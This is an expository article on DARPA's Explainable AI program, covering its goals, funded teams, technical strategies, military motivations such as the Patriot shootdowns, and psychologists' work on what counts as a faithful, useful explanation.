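# How DARPA's Explainable AI program defined explanation by operators' trust and appropriate reliance

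## What the DARPA program was and what it set out to do

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research, funded the Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) program from 2017 to 2021. The program addressed machine-learning systems that perform well but do not give users a usable explanation of why they produce a particular output. DARPA wanted explanations for people who depend on such systems at work, such as an intelligence analyst sorting through flagged video or an operator deciding whether to send a drone on a mission. An explanation succeeded if it helped that person understand the system, trust it as much as its performance warranted, and do the job better with it.

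### The agency and the program's course

The Department of Defense set up DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. The agency runs no laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), about 100 program managers pay companies, universities and other outside organizations to do the research. Most managers stay three to five years, and DARPA expects them to create new programs instead of inheriting old ones, so a program tends to reflect the ideas of the manager who created it.

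The program's first manager was David Gunning, who held master's degrees in computer science and cognitive psychology and had earlier managed the DARPA project that led to Apple's assistant Siri. He began his third stint at the agency in December 2015. DARPA formulated the program that same year, according to XAITK, the website of the program's software toolkit. The agency issued the call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), on 10 August 2016 as DARPA-BAA-16-53. Proposals were due by 1 November, work began in May 2017, and the program ended in 2021. By then its manager was Matt Turek, a computer-vision researcher who had joined the agency in July 2018, according to his official biography, DARPA's *Dr. Matt Turek*.

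### Why learned models are opaque

Early AI systems reasoned with symbols and rules that people had written. A medical program might have a rule that a certain stain and cell shape indicate a certain bacterium. When it reached a diagnosis, it could print the rules it had applied, in order. This printout, called an inference trace, gave its builders a natural starting point for an explanation. But rule-based systems were expensive to build and failed in situations their builders had not foreseen.

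Machine learning replaced hand-written rules with models that a computer fits to examples. A deep neural network, the most successful kind, consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by learned factors called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, often many millions of them, until the outputs match the examples well enough. A network's owner can print every step of the computation, but the steps are arithmetic on numbers that nobody assigned a meaning to, and an analyst who read them would learn nothing about why the network had labelled a scene as two trucks loading cargo. In an interview published as CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Turek dated the turn to such networks to 2012, when a network called AlexNet far outperformed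 earlier methods on an image-recognition benchmark and researchers soon adopted the new approach.

In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 progress report, Gunning and Aha wrote that even the old traces had fallen short of what users needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not by itself a sufficient explanation. A readable trace from a neural network would therefore not have been enough either.

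### The goal and the six questions

DARPA's stated goal was to create a set of machine-learning techniques that, together with effective explanations, would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. DARPA used "end user" to mean a person who depends on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions and therefore needs to know the reasons for them. The agency was already calling these people "future warfighters" in October 2016 on the program's public web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. "Warfighter" is the US military's word for its service members.

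The day after the solicitation came out, Gunning briefed prospective bidders. In his slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) set out the goal by listing six questions that existing systems left users with, alongside what users of an explainable system should be able to say.

| The user's question today | The user's position with an explainable system |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | I understand why |
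| Why not something else? | I understand why not |
| When do you succeed? | I know when you succeed |
| When do you fail? | I know when you fail |
| When can I trust you? | I know when to trust you |
| How do I correct an error? | I know why you erred |

"Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" concern a single decision. The questions about success, failure and trust concern the system as a whole, including how it will behave in situations the user has not yet met. The pair in the bottom row does not quite match, since a user may know why a system erred but be unable to correct it. DARPA was hesitant about correction throughout. It wrote in the solicitation that users would "perhaps" learn to correct mistakes, and acknowledged that this was beyond most machine-learning techniques of the day. Its slides listed correction as "extra credit". None of the six questions is directly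 about what a system is trying to achieve, although an answer to "Why did you do that?" could include a goal. One of the teams DARPA later funded, at the research company PARC, did want its explanations to convey the system's goals.

Most of the promises in the right-hand column concern the user's mental model, the psychologists' term for a person's understanding of how a system works and what it will do. An operator who has noticed that a drone's vision system loses people in the shade of trees, and who expects it to do so again, has a partial mental model of it. People can be sure of a mental model that is wrong, so Gunning and Aha's measure of mental models included the user's ability to predict the system's behaviour in new situations.

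Gunning and Aha held that researchers had to judge an explanation by how it helps people, although an automatic score for explainability would be convenient. Inspecting the software cannot show what a user has understood, so this requires human-subject studies, in which participants carry out a task with the system, typically some with explanations and some without, while researchers record their decisions, predictions and ratings. In a July 2021 presentation, *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*, Turek put the program's total at about 12,700 participants. Some 10,800 of them worked through an experiment unmonitored, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A researcher guided the other 1,900, in person or by video call. Gunning had already anticipated "surrogate users" in his 2016 speaking notes, so these totals should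 not be read as a count of analysts and operators.

### Teams, phases and test problems

Eleven teams built the explainable systems, work the solicitation called Technical Area 1. Each team had to include both machine-learning researchers and specialists in human-computer interaction, because DARPA wanted them to design the model together with its explanation interface, which presents explanations and lets the user question them. Gunning had told bidders to expect roughly $800,000 to $2 million per team per year. Based on those planning figures rather than spending records, eleven teams would cost about $35 million to $88 million over four years.

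A twelfth team, Technical Area 2, studied the psychology of explanation and advised the other teams. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) led it, under Robert Hoffman. DARPA chose the Naval Research Laboratory, a government laboratory, as evaluator without inviting bids, and David Aha led the evaluation.

The developers worked on problems from two areas of military interest. In data analytics, an analyst receives recommendations from algorithms that search large collections of video, images and text. The algorithms raise false alarms that the analyst has to weed out, and their accuracy can slip as the incoming data change. The machine-learning task is classification, which means assigning each item to a category. In autonomy, an operator has to decide how and when to use a self-directing system, often in conditions its designers did not plan for. The system learns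 by reinforcement learning. It tries actions, in this program mostly in simulation, and comes to favour those that earn a higher numerical reward over a sequence of steps. DARPA asked for explanations of the higher-level choices that matter to a mission and had little interest in low-level motor control.

The two kinds of user also need explanations at different times. In Gunning's slides, the analyst reads an explanation alongside each recommendation before deciding what to pursue. The operator gets one in a review after the mission and then decides which future tasks to delegate.

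The line-up below follows the program update that Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gave that November, with details from Gunning and Aha.

| Lead organisation | Approach | Problem area |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Additional networks that justify a network's output | Both |
| Charles River Analytics | Experiments on a trained model, yielding a causal model of it | Both |
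| UCLA | Structured graphs of scenes, events and plans | Both |
| Oregon State | Game-playing programs with choice points that experts can annotate | Autonomy |
| PARC | A cognitive model between a drone's neural network and the user | Autonomy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Explainable reinforcement learning | Autonomy |
| SRI International | Answers about images, with the visual evidence for them | Data analytics |
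| Raytheon BBN | Network units matched to nameable concepts | Data analytics |
| UT Dallas | Probabilistic logic models of activities in video | Data analytics |
| Texas A&M | Simple models that mimic deep ones | Data analytics |
| Rutgers | Training examples chosen to teach the user what a model infers | Data analytics |

The solicitation laid out two phases. For the first 18 months, developers would demonstrate their systems on problems of their own choosing. For the next 30 months, they would work on common problems set by the evaluator, which would have made the systems comparable. In 2019, Gunning and Aha described a looser arrangement in which the developers and the evaluator both selected the second-phase problems. The first formal evaluations took place in the autumn of 2018.

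### Three technical strategies

DARPA did not prescribe a method. DARPA offered bidders three strategies as illustrations and invited combinations of them, or something different altogether.

Deep explanation keeps the neural network but alters it, or its training, so that what it learns is easier to explain. Raytheon BBN's team matched individual units to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the system could justify the label "bicycle" by reporting that it had found both. Another option in the solicitation was to train a second network to write explanations of the first, without working out what the first network's internal features stand for. Because the second network is trained to produce good explanatory sentences, its explanations may be convincing but unfaithful, meaning that they do not describe what actually determined the first network's output.

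The second strategy, interpretable models, means learning a model that a person can read directly. The standard example is a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in an answer. DARPA also cited Bayesian rule lists, which a 2015 study had used to predict strokes. With this method, a computer learns a short, ordered list of if-then rules from data, and the list is both the model and its explanation. DARPA accepted that such models might perform worse than the best available models.

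Model induction leaves the original model unchanged and treats it as a black box. The solicitation's example was a method that Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin had published in 2016. To explain one prediction, their program varies the input many times, records how the black box responds, and fits a simple model to those responses that holds near that input. This works on almost any system, but the user sees an approximation. DARPA also suggested that techniques of this family might "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, a word that leaves open whether the explanation has to be the true one.

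### The assumed trade-off

The three strategies rested on an assumption that predictive accuracy and explainability conflict. DARPA wrote in 2016 that there "is an inherent tension" between the two. It said the best-performing methods, such as deep learning, were often the least explainable, while the most explainable, such as decision trees, were less accurate. Gunning charted this, placing deep learning high on accuracy and low on explainability, and decision trees the other way round. He labelled the explainability scale "notional", and the positions on it roughly reflected expert opinion rather than measurements. Three years later Gunning and Aha wrote only that there "seems to be" such a tension. The program therefore funded a range of techniques so that future developers could choose how much accuracy to give up, if any. It also aimed to make each technique more explainable at the same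 level of performance.

One of the program's own results complicated the assumption. Berkeley researchers built a technique called Guided Zoom, which uses an explanation algorithm to check an image classifier's predictions. The algorithm finds the evidence in the picture behind the classifier's initial predictions. Guided Zoom then compares that evidence with the evidence the classifier relied on in training, and a mismatch can change the final answer. Turek reported that this raised a standard image network's accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird pictures, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The method helped most where categories look very similar, such as variants of the same aircraft.

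These gains are modest and do not refute the chart. The classifier is still a deep network that nobody can read, so the result does not show that a readable model can match one. It does show that work on explanation need not reduce accuracy and can sometimes increase it. The figures also measure only the classifier. The solicitation had the evaluator score a model's performance separately from explanation effectiveness, the program's term for how much an explanation helps the person using the system, and better performance does not imply a more effective explanation.

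## Why success was defined by the person using the system

DARPA scored explanations separately from accuracy because of the people it wanted them to serve. In the solicitation, DARPA reasoned that end users depend on a system's output and "therefore" need to understand it. That inference needs some support, because people depend on lifts, antibiotics and weather forecasts without understanding them, and mostly come to no harm. DARPA treated its users differently because of the decisions it expected them to make.

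### The analyst and the test operator

An intelligence analyst has to decide which of an algorithm's recommendations deserve more resources, which to report as evidence, and whether each one supports or contradicts a working hypothesis. As an invented example, suppose a program screens 100,000 video clips, of which 100 show the activity the analyst is looking for. The program catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so the analyst gets 1,089 clips, of which 999 are false alarms. Knowing the error rates would not help the analyst choose among these clips, because the rates are averages. A confidence score for each clip would help the analyst rank them. An explanation could also point to the evidence, such as a lowered tailgate at a certain moment, for the analyst to check and accept or reject.

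DARPA also expected the analyst to detect model drift, the loss of accuracy as data changes. If smugglers switch from trucks to vans, a program that learned from trucks will keep producing labels in the same format. Explanations may expose some drift, because the reasons given for flagged items start to look odd. They cannot expose all of it, because the analyst never sees an explanation for a van the program failed to flag.

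For autonomous systems, DARPA's example of a user was a test operator, such as a test pilot, whose trials help the military decide how to use a new system. DARPA also expected missions that nobody had anticipated, so the trials would cover only some of the situations the system would face. If an operator learns that a drone turned back because it mistook a shadow for a wall, they can expect trouble at other sites with strong shadows. That trouble would be much harder to predict if they knew only that the drone had turned back on two flights out of twenty.

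By 2019, Gunning and Aha had replaced the test operator with someone who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route and needs to understand its decision-making to use it properly on later missions. A test operator helps evaluate a system and decides on behalf of other people, while the person sending the vehicle is an ordinary user with a task to finish. DARPA treated them as the same kind of user because each can decline to use the system and neither has to be able to build or repair it. The definition leaves out people who make no decision with the output, however much it affects them, such as the smugglers in the video or a bystander whom the system mistakes for a smuggler.

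### Users the program recognised later

TechTalks' interview with Gunning, *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), presented the program's focus on end users as one thing that distinguished it from several other organisations' explainable AI projects. By the program's end, its managers had a longer list of people to consider. Turek placed AI experts, test specialists, service members, commanders, policymakers and regulators on a timeline from a system's first concept, through acceptance testing, to operational use and regulatory review.

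These people want different things from an explanation. On Turek's chart, developers use explanations of a system's finer details to modify it. Service members use explanations to make decisions and to justify their actions. Policymakers and regulators need to know that a system's patterns of decisions are defensible and comply with policy. One technique may serve several groups. Rutgers and GE Healthcare built a tool that uses selected examples to explain a medical-imaging program's decisions, and intended it for both developers checking the algorithm and radiologists reading a scan.

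DARPA judged success by whether the person doing the job made better decisions, which is a reasonable test for the analyst and the operator but a poor one for several others on the longer list. An explanation that helps a soldier make one decision may be useless to a regulator reviewing thousands. A developer may learn a great deal from an explanation that reveals a fault, even if no soldier could follow it. DARPA did not change the program's goal to cover these cases.

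### The argument from need to explanation

DARPA never set out its reasoning as a formal argument. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows.

| Step | Whether DARPA stated it |
|---|---|
| The military will field learned systems whose workings users cannot inspect. | Yes, as a forecast |
| The value of these systems depends on people using them when they are right and overruling them when they are wrong. | No; reconstructed from the users' tasks and the phrase "appropriately trust" |
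| People who do not understand a system misjudge when it is right. | No; reconstructed from the claim that users need understanding |
| Explanations supply the understanding. | Yes, as an expectation |
| Researchers should therefore judge explanations by what they do for users. | Yes |

DARPA expected the Department of Defense to develop, test and use a variety of autonomous systems. It described machine-learning models in its slides for bidders as "opaque, non-intuitive, and difficult for people to understand". DARPA also wrote that effective explanations "would greatly help" with all of the analyst's tasks.

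DARPA wrote that AI systems' inability to explain themselves would limit their effectiveness. This follows only if the user's decisions largely determine how much good the system does, and if users tend to decide badly without explanations. The argument would not apply to a fully automatic system that nobody can overrule.

The technical part of the solicitation gives no evidence for these steps, although the Pentagon had some in its autonomy studies, its policy on autonomous weapons and its past accidents. DARPA cited none of these there, so they cannot show where Gunning got his ideas, but they are evidence that people elsewhere in the department had reached similar views, in some cases years earlier.

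### Too little trust and too much

The Defense Science Board is a committee of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense. Its *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) was about machines the military underused. Automatic take-off and landing, navigation between set points and automatic return to base after a loss of communications all worked, but the services used them inconsistently. The Board named operators' lack of trust as one obstacle. It also blamed poor design and the pressure of war, which had led the military to field systems without adequate support, training or plans for their use. Lawfare's *Defense Science Board on Autonomous Systems* highlighted another of the Board's complaints, that treating autonomy as a "black box" encouraged commanders to think in terms of "us versus the computer".

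The Board recommended training techniques that "explicitly build trust" in autonomous systems. Such training makes sense when people avoid a reliable system, but it would do harm if the system were unreliable.

Four years later, the Board shifted its emphasis to matching trust to what a system could do, which is close to DARPA's "appropriately trust". In June 2016, two months before DARPA's call for proposals, the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* urged the department to adopt autonomy faster but warned that both over-trust and under-trust would lead people to misapply it. The Board noted that trust is complex and has many dimensions, citing an article whose first author was R. R. Hoffman, the psychologist who later led DARPA's psychology team.

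The 2016 study also explained why an operator might misjudge a machine. A machine may have sensors and data that its human partners lack, so it may work from different assumptions about the same scene. Some algorithms, including deep neural networks, may reach conclusions in a very different way from people. A system that keeps learning after deployment may no longer behave as its operator remembers. The Board counted more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft in the US inventory, 40% of all military aircraft, but the automation it had found in wide use four years earlier mostly handled flying and navigation. In 2016, learned systems that made opaque decisions in the field were still mostly a future possibility.

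The Board wanted operators to understand a machine's goals as well as its competence. Its example was a number of commercial aviation accidents in the 1990s that occurred because the crew and the flight management computer had different goals. The crew might be trying to stay on the glide slope, the descending path to the runway, while the computer was executing a go-around, breaking off the landing and climbing away. Engineers had deliberately programmed the go-around, but the crew did not expect it at that moment. The Board thought that teams of people and machines were bound to fail if the operator did not understand the machine's goals well. The six questions that DARPA published that August did not single out goals.

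### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. It tracks objects in the sky, classifies them and recommends or carries out engagements. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, nine of them against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. One aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, Patriot's operators had wrongly identified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions. The other was a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

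Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, where the Army ran its air-defence school, worried about what he called his operators' "absolute trust in automation". He asked the Army Research Laboratory how such incidents had become almost inevitable in the branch. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) described what the laboratory's psychologists found after months of reading inquiry documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train.

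The problems began long before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified the objects it tracked. Developers did not fully correct this in later software, and crew training did not cover it. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the units developed a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question". Training relied on rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. As the system took over more of the work, crews went from operating it to mainly supervising it, but their training and procedures did not change to match. Hawley called the result automation bias, an over-reliance on automation.

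The Patriot case supports the claim that people who do not know when a system fails will follow it when it does, but it gives less support to DARPA's remedy. Patriot ran conventional software, so the crews' ignorance did not come from the opacity of a learned model. Testers had already found the fault, and the Army could have told the crews about it in a briefing. Hawley's team recommended reexamining operators' roles and developing more expert crews. The Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005) recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. Neither recommended a system that explains its classifications, although better displays might have included some explanation.

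Other investigators doubted that trust was the main problem. The Board found a complex chain of failures but often had too little data to establish exact causes. It wrote that the military's electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004), announcing the British findings to Parliament, listed a failure of the Tornado's own identification equipment among several contributory factors and said that no single cause was to blame. The American inquiry, summarised in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the malfunction to a disconnect between Army users and software contractors during development, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army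 could not have prevented it.

These accounts are largely compatible. Crews trusted the software too readily, but they also had little other information. The Board found that batteries had poor connections to other air-defence systems, and that some had weak connections even to their own battalion headquarters. An explanation of the software's classification might have led an operator to doubt it, but the operator would still have needed an independent way to check it, and the explanation could not have fixed the transponder.

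### Human judgment as a requirement

Patriot crews had the authority to intervene, but an inadequately trained crew adds no judgment even when it is present. Hawley returned to the case in *Patriot Wars* (2017), an essay on automation and the Patriot system. In a passage that Breaking Defense quoted, he wrote that an automated system with such a crew is a "de facto fully automated system".

Pentagon policy assumes that the person does add some. Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in November 2012, sets out rules for autonomy in weapons. As the Defense Science Board summarised it in 2016, the directive does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, but it puts them through a more rigorous review and requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force. It distinguishes weapons according to what the human does:

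- With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the targets and authorises the attack.
- With a human-supervised autonomous weapon, a person can step in and stop an engagement, except in certain time-critical attacks on platforms or installations.
- An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

A duty to exercise judgment partly supports the view that users need to understand a system, since a person cannot judge a recommendation well without some idea of when it is likely to be wrong. But the directive relies mainly on extensive testing and senior review. It also calls for an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with traceable feedback on the system's status. An interface can meet this standard by showing clearly what a weapon is doing, without explaining why. DARPA's own examples also did not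 involve firing weapons. The analyst sorts video and the test operator plans missions, and both have more time to read an explanation than a missile crew under attack.

### Explanation as the remedy

The Army had already tried explanation in training. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (2004), by Michael van Lent, William Fisher and Michael Mancuso, describes the explanation system in Full Spectrum Command, a training game for Army officers with AI-controlled soldiers. DARPA cited the paper among earlier works in its solicitation. Users found the simulated soldiers' actions harder to understand as such programs grew more complex, so the developers let trainees question the soldiers about their behaviour in a review after the exercise. Gunning planned similar reviews after drone missions.

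The precedent shows that explanation could be built into a military tool, but not that it improves reliance. Officers played the game to learn tactics and did not have to decide whether to accept a machine's advice on a real mission. The game's soldiers also ran on symbolic AI, which can supply a readable trace.

In 2016 the Defense Science Board recommended explanation for operational systems too. It wanted machines to justify their recommendations to commanders and to keep an understandable record of their reasoning that people could audit later. It also saw explanation as one way to ease an old problem with automation, which is that a person busy with another task often cannot take over suddenly when the machine gets into difficulty, because diagnosing the situation takes time. That person can diagnose it faster if the system has already been explaining what it is doing and why.

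The Board offered these as sensible design principles and cited no experiments showing that explanations lead people to trust machines appropriately. DARPA had no such evidence either when it launched the program. Its definition of success dealt well with that uncertainty, because in the planned evaluations a system's decisions and explanations could contribute "positively or negatively" to the user's performance. Developers could therefore discover that an explanation had made the user perform worse. Measuring only the explanation's technical quality would have meant assuming that it helped the user.

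### Could testing do the job instead?

A critic could agree that misplaced trust is dangerous and still deny that users need to understand how a system works. Testers could establish how often the system errs and under what conditions, and people could then follow a rule about when to use it. The philosopher Alex John London defended a similar position for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they had good reason to, because experience had shown that it was effective. London argued that carefully validating a medical AI system matters more than explaining its reasoning, and that patients may suffer if regulators prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one.

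The approach works well when new cases resemble the ones in the tests. DARPA in effect replied that military users cannot count on this, because field conditions depart from the design specifications. The Defense Science Board reported in 2012 that troops had used unmanned systems in ways the engineers never anticipated, and that the systems then in the field had been deployed without going through the formal test process because of the urgency of war. In its study of Patriot, the board judged that the largely automatic mode suited heavy missile attacks. The crews in Iraq instead faced nine ballistic missiles over 30 days, amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Under those conditions, even a very low misclassification rate was likely to produce a tragedy.

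Opponents also try to deceive military systems. The Defense Science Board pointed out in 2016 that companies can often arrange the environment to suit a machine, as in a warehouse, while the armed forces must operate in whatever environment they find. If a machine keeps learning after it is tested, the original tests will no longer show how it behaves, even if the environment stays the same.

All this is a strong reason not to rely on a single certificate issued before deployment, but a weaker reason to provide explanations, since other measures address the same problem. The Board proposed testing systems throughout their lives and building machines that monitor themselves and warn people when they are operating outside their design limits. It also suggested giving operators a record of a system's training and experience, like a soldier's service record. An intelligence unit worried about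 drift could have analysts check a random sample of the clips that the program did not flag, to catch vans that no explanation would reveal. These measures help people decide when to rely on a system without telling them why it made a particular decision.

In *"Trust but Verify"* (2018), Heather Roff and David Danks took DARPA's side of the argument further by setting a more demanding standard for trust in autonomous weapons. They argued that people can trust an ordinary tool because it is predictable, but that a truly autonomous weapon will not be predictable enough in the changing conditions of war. Warfighters would need a deeper kind of trust, based on an understanding of the weapon's values, beliefs and dispositions. Roff and Danks thought the military's existing procurement and training practices ruled this out. An operator might be able to predict a drone's behaviour on most missions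 and still not know what it would prioritize in an unforeseen situation.

Testing alone was not enough in the Patriot case. It found the misclassification problem, but people still died, partly because the results did not reach the crews. However, a sheet of paper listing the known faults could have informed the crews as well as any explanation interface. DARPA planned to compare its explainable systems with existing machine-learning systems that had only a basic interface. That comparison can show whether explanations are better than none, but to find out whether users needed explanations in particular, DARPA would also have had to compare them with a good briefing, better training or an alarm for unfamiliar conditions.

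## What counted as an explanation, and how psychologists shaped the answer

Whether an explainable system helps more than a good briefing depends partly on what counts as an explanation. In 2019, Gunning and Aha gave DARPA's definition of an explainable AI system as one that can explain its rationale to a human user, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey an understanding of how it will behave in the future. The drone that turned back because it mistook a shadow for a wall would meet this definition if its interface marked the supposed wall on the video, warned that the vision system does poorly in strong shadow, and gave the operator a fair idea of what would happen at the next site.

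Only the mark on the video is an explanation in the everyday sense. The warning and the forecast could come from a manual, and a system could give both without explaining why it fails in shadow. Much of a good briefing would therefore count as explanation under DARPA's definition if the system delivered it.

DARPA called its subject "explainable" AI rather than interpretable, comprehensible or transparent AI. Gunning and Aha wrote that the name reflected the aim of using effective explanations to make systems easier to understand, and the researchers' interest in the psychology of explanation. The program's psychologists objected to the alternatives. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) says that in computer science, a system is interpretable if someone can formally determine that its outputs are optimal or correct. A linear model, which multiplies each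 input by a weight and adds up the results, is simple in this formal sense, but one with hundreds of weights would still explain very little to most people. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) prefers "apparent" to "transparent", because people cannot see a transparent thing.

### Cause, justification and understanding

Gunning and Aha illustrated explainable AI with a system that labels a picture as a cat and adds that it has fur, whiskers and claws. That short list could be an explanation in three different senses:

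- It is a true account of the cause if the fur, whiskers and claws led the model to produce the label.
- It is a justification if fur, whiskers and claws are good reasons to call an animal a cat, whatever the model responded to.
- It is a successful exchange if the user comes away with a better understanding of what the system can recognise and when it will go wrong.

Suppose the model learned from photographs in which most of the cats sat on sofas, and it responds mainly to the sofa. The list still justifies the label, because the animal is a cat, but it is wrong about what produced the label. A user who relied on the list would not expect the system to label a dog on a sofa as a cat. A printout of the network's weights would be accurate but useless to the user.

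DARPA used all three senses in its documents without distinguishing them. In the evaluation framework it showed bidders, the system gives the user an explanation that "justifies" its recommendation, decision or action, and the user then bases a decision on that explanation. Gunning and Aha reprinted that wording three years later. Justification is an awkward aim for a program about appropriate trust, because software that always gives reasons for accepting the system's answer will do so even when the answer is wrong.

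The solicitation moved further from the true cause in its passage on model induction, which treats the original model as a black box. DARPA suggested that richer techniques might use "abduction, reasoning, and story generation" to "rationalize" plausible explanations of the system's reasoning. Abduction means reasoning from an observation to the hypothesis that best explains it, as a doctor reasons from symptoms to a disease. A developer who uses it is at least trying to find the real cause and can test the hypothesis on new inputs, whereas story generation doesn't involve looking for the real cause. DARPA put "rationalize" in quotation marks, and in ordinary English the word means finding respectable reasons for something after the fact. A false explanation can also be plausible, because plausibility depends on how the explanation strikes its reader.

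DARPA was listing research options, not telling anyone to deceive users, and some developer teams set themselves a stricter standard. Charles River Analytics systematically included or removed concepts that people use, recorded how the model's output changed, and built a causal model from the results. Berkeley's team described its main challenges as generating accurate explanations of a model's behaviour and choosing the ones most useful to the user. But the measures in DARPA's framework mainly concerned the user's satisfaction, mental model, task performance and trust, and none directly tested whether an explanation was true.

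The psychologists centred explanation on the user's understanding. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, wrote that being an explanation "is not a property of statements, it is an interaction". In their 2019 review, Mueller and colleagues named four things that interact: the material offered, what the learner already knows and believes, the situation, and the learner's goals in it. Material is only a candidate explanation until it has a good effect on a particular person.

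On this view, a diagram of a network's layers may be an explanation for an engineer but not for an intelligence analyst. A plain description can become an explanation if it supplies what a user was missing, even if nobody meant it as one. Oddly, this means nobody can tell whether a text is an explanation by reading it. Someone has to give it to users and find out what they learn.

The team warned developers against confusing explanation with justification, although it used "justification" in two ways. Sometimes the word meant a formal argument that convinces a computer scientist that a system's design is sound. More often it meant the reason for a single decision, which researchers call a local explanation, as opposed to a global explanation of how the system works in general. Mueller and colleagues found that most experiments on explainable systems had given people only local justifications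 and left them to work out the general pattern. They also worried that justifications can be aimed more at persuading people than at informing them.

### Faithfulness among the criteria

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the system's output. Researchers call this property fidelity, and the psychology team usually called it veridicality. *Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, 2019) lists "Veridicality or Fidelity" first among the criteria for good explanations that the team gathered from the literature. The team also wrote a checklist for independent judges. XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist* describes good explanations as accurate about what they explain, plausible, consistent, clear, useful and suitably detailed.

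The team considered faithfulness part of a good explanation but did not strictly require it. In their 2019 review, Mueller and colleagues defined veridicality as not contradicting "the ideal model" in any way, then added that inaccurate explanations sometimes work better for some users and purposes. They suggested that a user might prefer a simple and perhaps even misleading explanation if it helped them avoid error.

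An untrue explanation can sometimes lead operators to rely on a system appropriately. Suppose a search drone finds only one in five of the people standing under trees. Telling operators that it cannot see anyone under trees is untrue, but it will make them send people to search the woods. This falsehood is safe because whoever wrote it knew the true figure and understated it out of caution. Software that automatically generates plausible explanations offers no such assurance, and may be just as likely to report that the woods are clear.

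Faithfulness is also harder to judge than the other items on the checklist. The judges examine an explanation before anyone uses it and apart from any particular use. They can see whether it is clear and consistent, but they would have to experiment on the system to find out whether it is faithful, such as by covering the cat's whiskers and checking whether the label changes. Image researchers routinely erase one region of a picture after another, and treat a region as critical if the system's decision changes substantially without it.

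The experiments that the team reviewed revealed little about how much faithfulness matters to users. Mueller and colleagues reported that none of them included a comparison group that received plainly deficient explanations. Such studies can show that people do better with an explanation than without one, but not that they would have done worse with a bad one. Researchers still have not agreed on criteria for evaluating explainable systems. Speith, of the University of Bayreuth, found nearly 250 proposed properties in a preliminary review of 160 publications.

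### What DARPA asked the psychologists to do

DARPA wanted its psychology team to summarize current psychological theories of explanation, with a draft due after six months and a final version after twelve. The team was also to use those theories to build a computational model that would predict how effective a given explanation would be, due after 24 months. In each year of the second phase, the team would check the model's predictions against the results of the developers' systems.

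William Clancey writes in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* that the team's core members were Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein of the company MacroCognition, Shane Mueller of Michigan Technological University and himself. Clancey had studied explanation in rule-based systems in the 1980s.

The team finished its summary in February 2018 and published a version with nearly 200 more references a year later. Mueller and colleagues wrote that, strictly speaking, psychology had no comprehensive theories of explanation, meaning well-formed theories that make strong predictions. This was their main finding about psychology, and it was a setback for the rest of the plan. Psychology did have a long list of separate hypotheses, many with experimental support.

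Several of these hypotheses are warnings for designers of explanations. People prefer explanations that cite a single cause, and they demand disproportionately more evidence to accept a complex one. They will judge an explanation good even when its reasoning has gaps. They tend to overestimate how well they understand a complex system, an error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. An explanation that emphasises a general pattern can make people overlook the exceptions that an analyst or operator has to catch.

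Mueller and colleagues urged caution about the evidence. Most of the experiments used college students solving simplified problems, or schoolchildren. Neither group has much in common with drone operators, and researchers had often generalised from simple laboratory tasks to people's understanding of complex systems.

### Tools for people explaining a system to themselves

The team therefore also did naturalistic research, studying how people make sense of complicated systems outside the laboratory. It collected cases in which one person had explained to another how a complex system worked. The distinction between local and global explanation was less clear in these cases than in theory. People describing how a system works in general used particular incidents as examples, and people describing a particular incident drew general lessons from it.

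The psychologists also concluded that people try to fit whatever explanatory material they receive to what they already believe, notice what does not fit, and look for more. The team called this self-explanation. Designers should therefore give users good material to reason with instead of "spoon feeding" them the output of an explanation algorithm.

In 2019 Klein, Hoffman and Mueller turned this advice into the Self-Explanation Scorecard, which ranks the kinds of material a system can offer.

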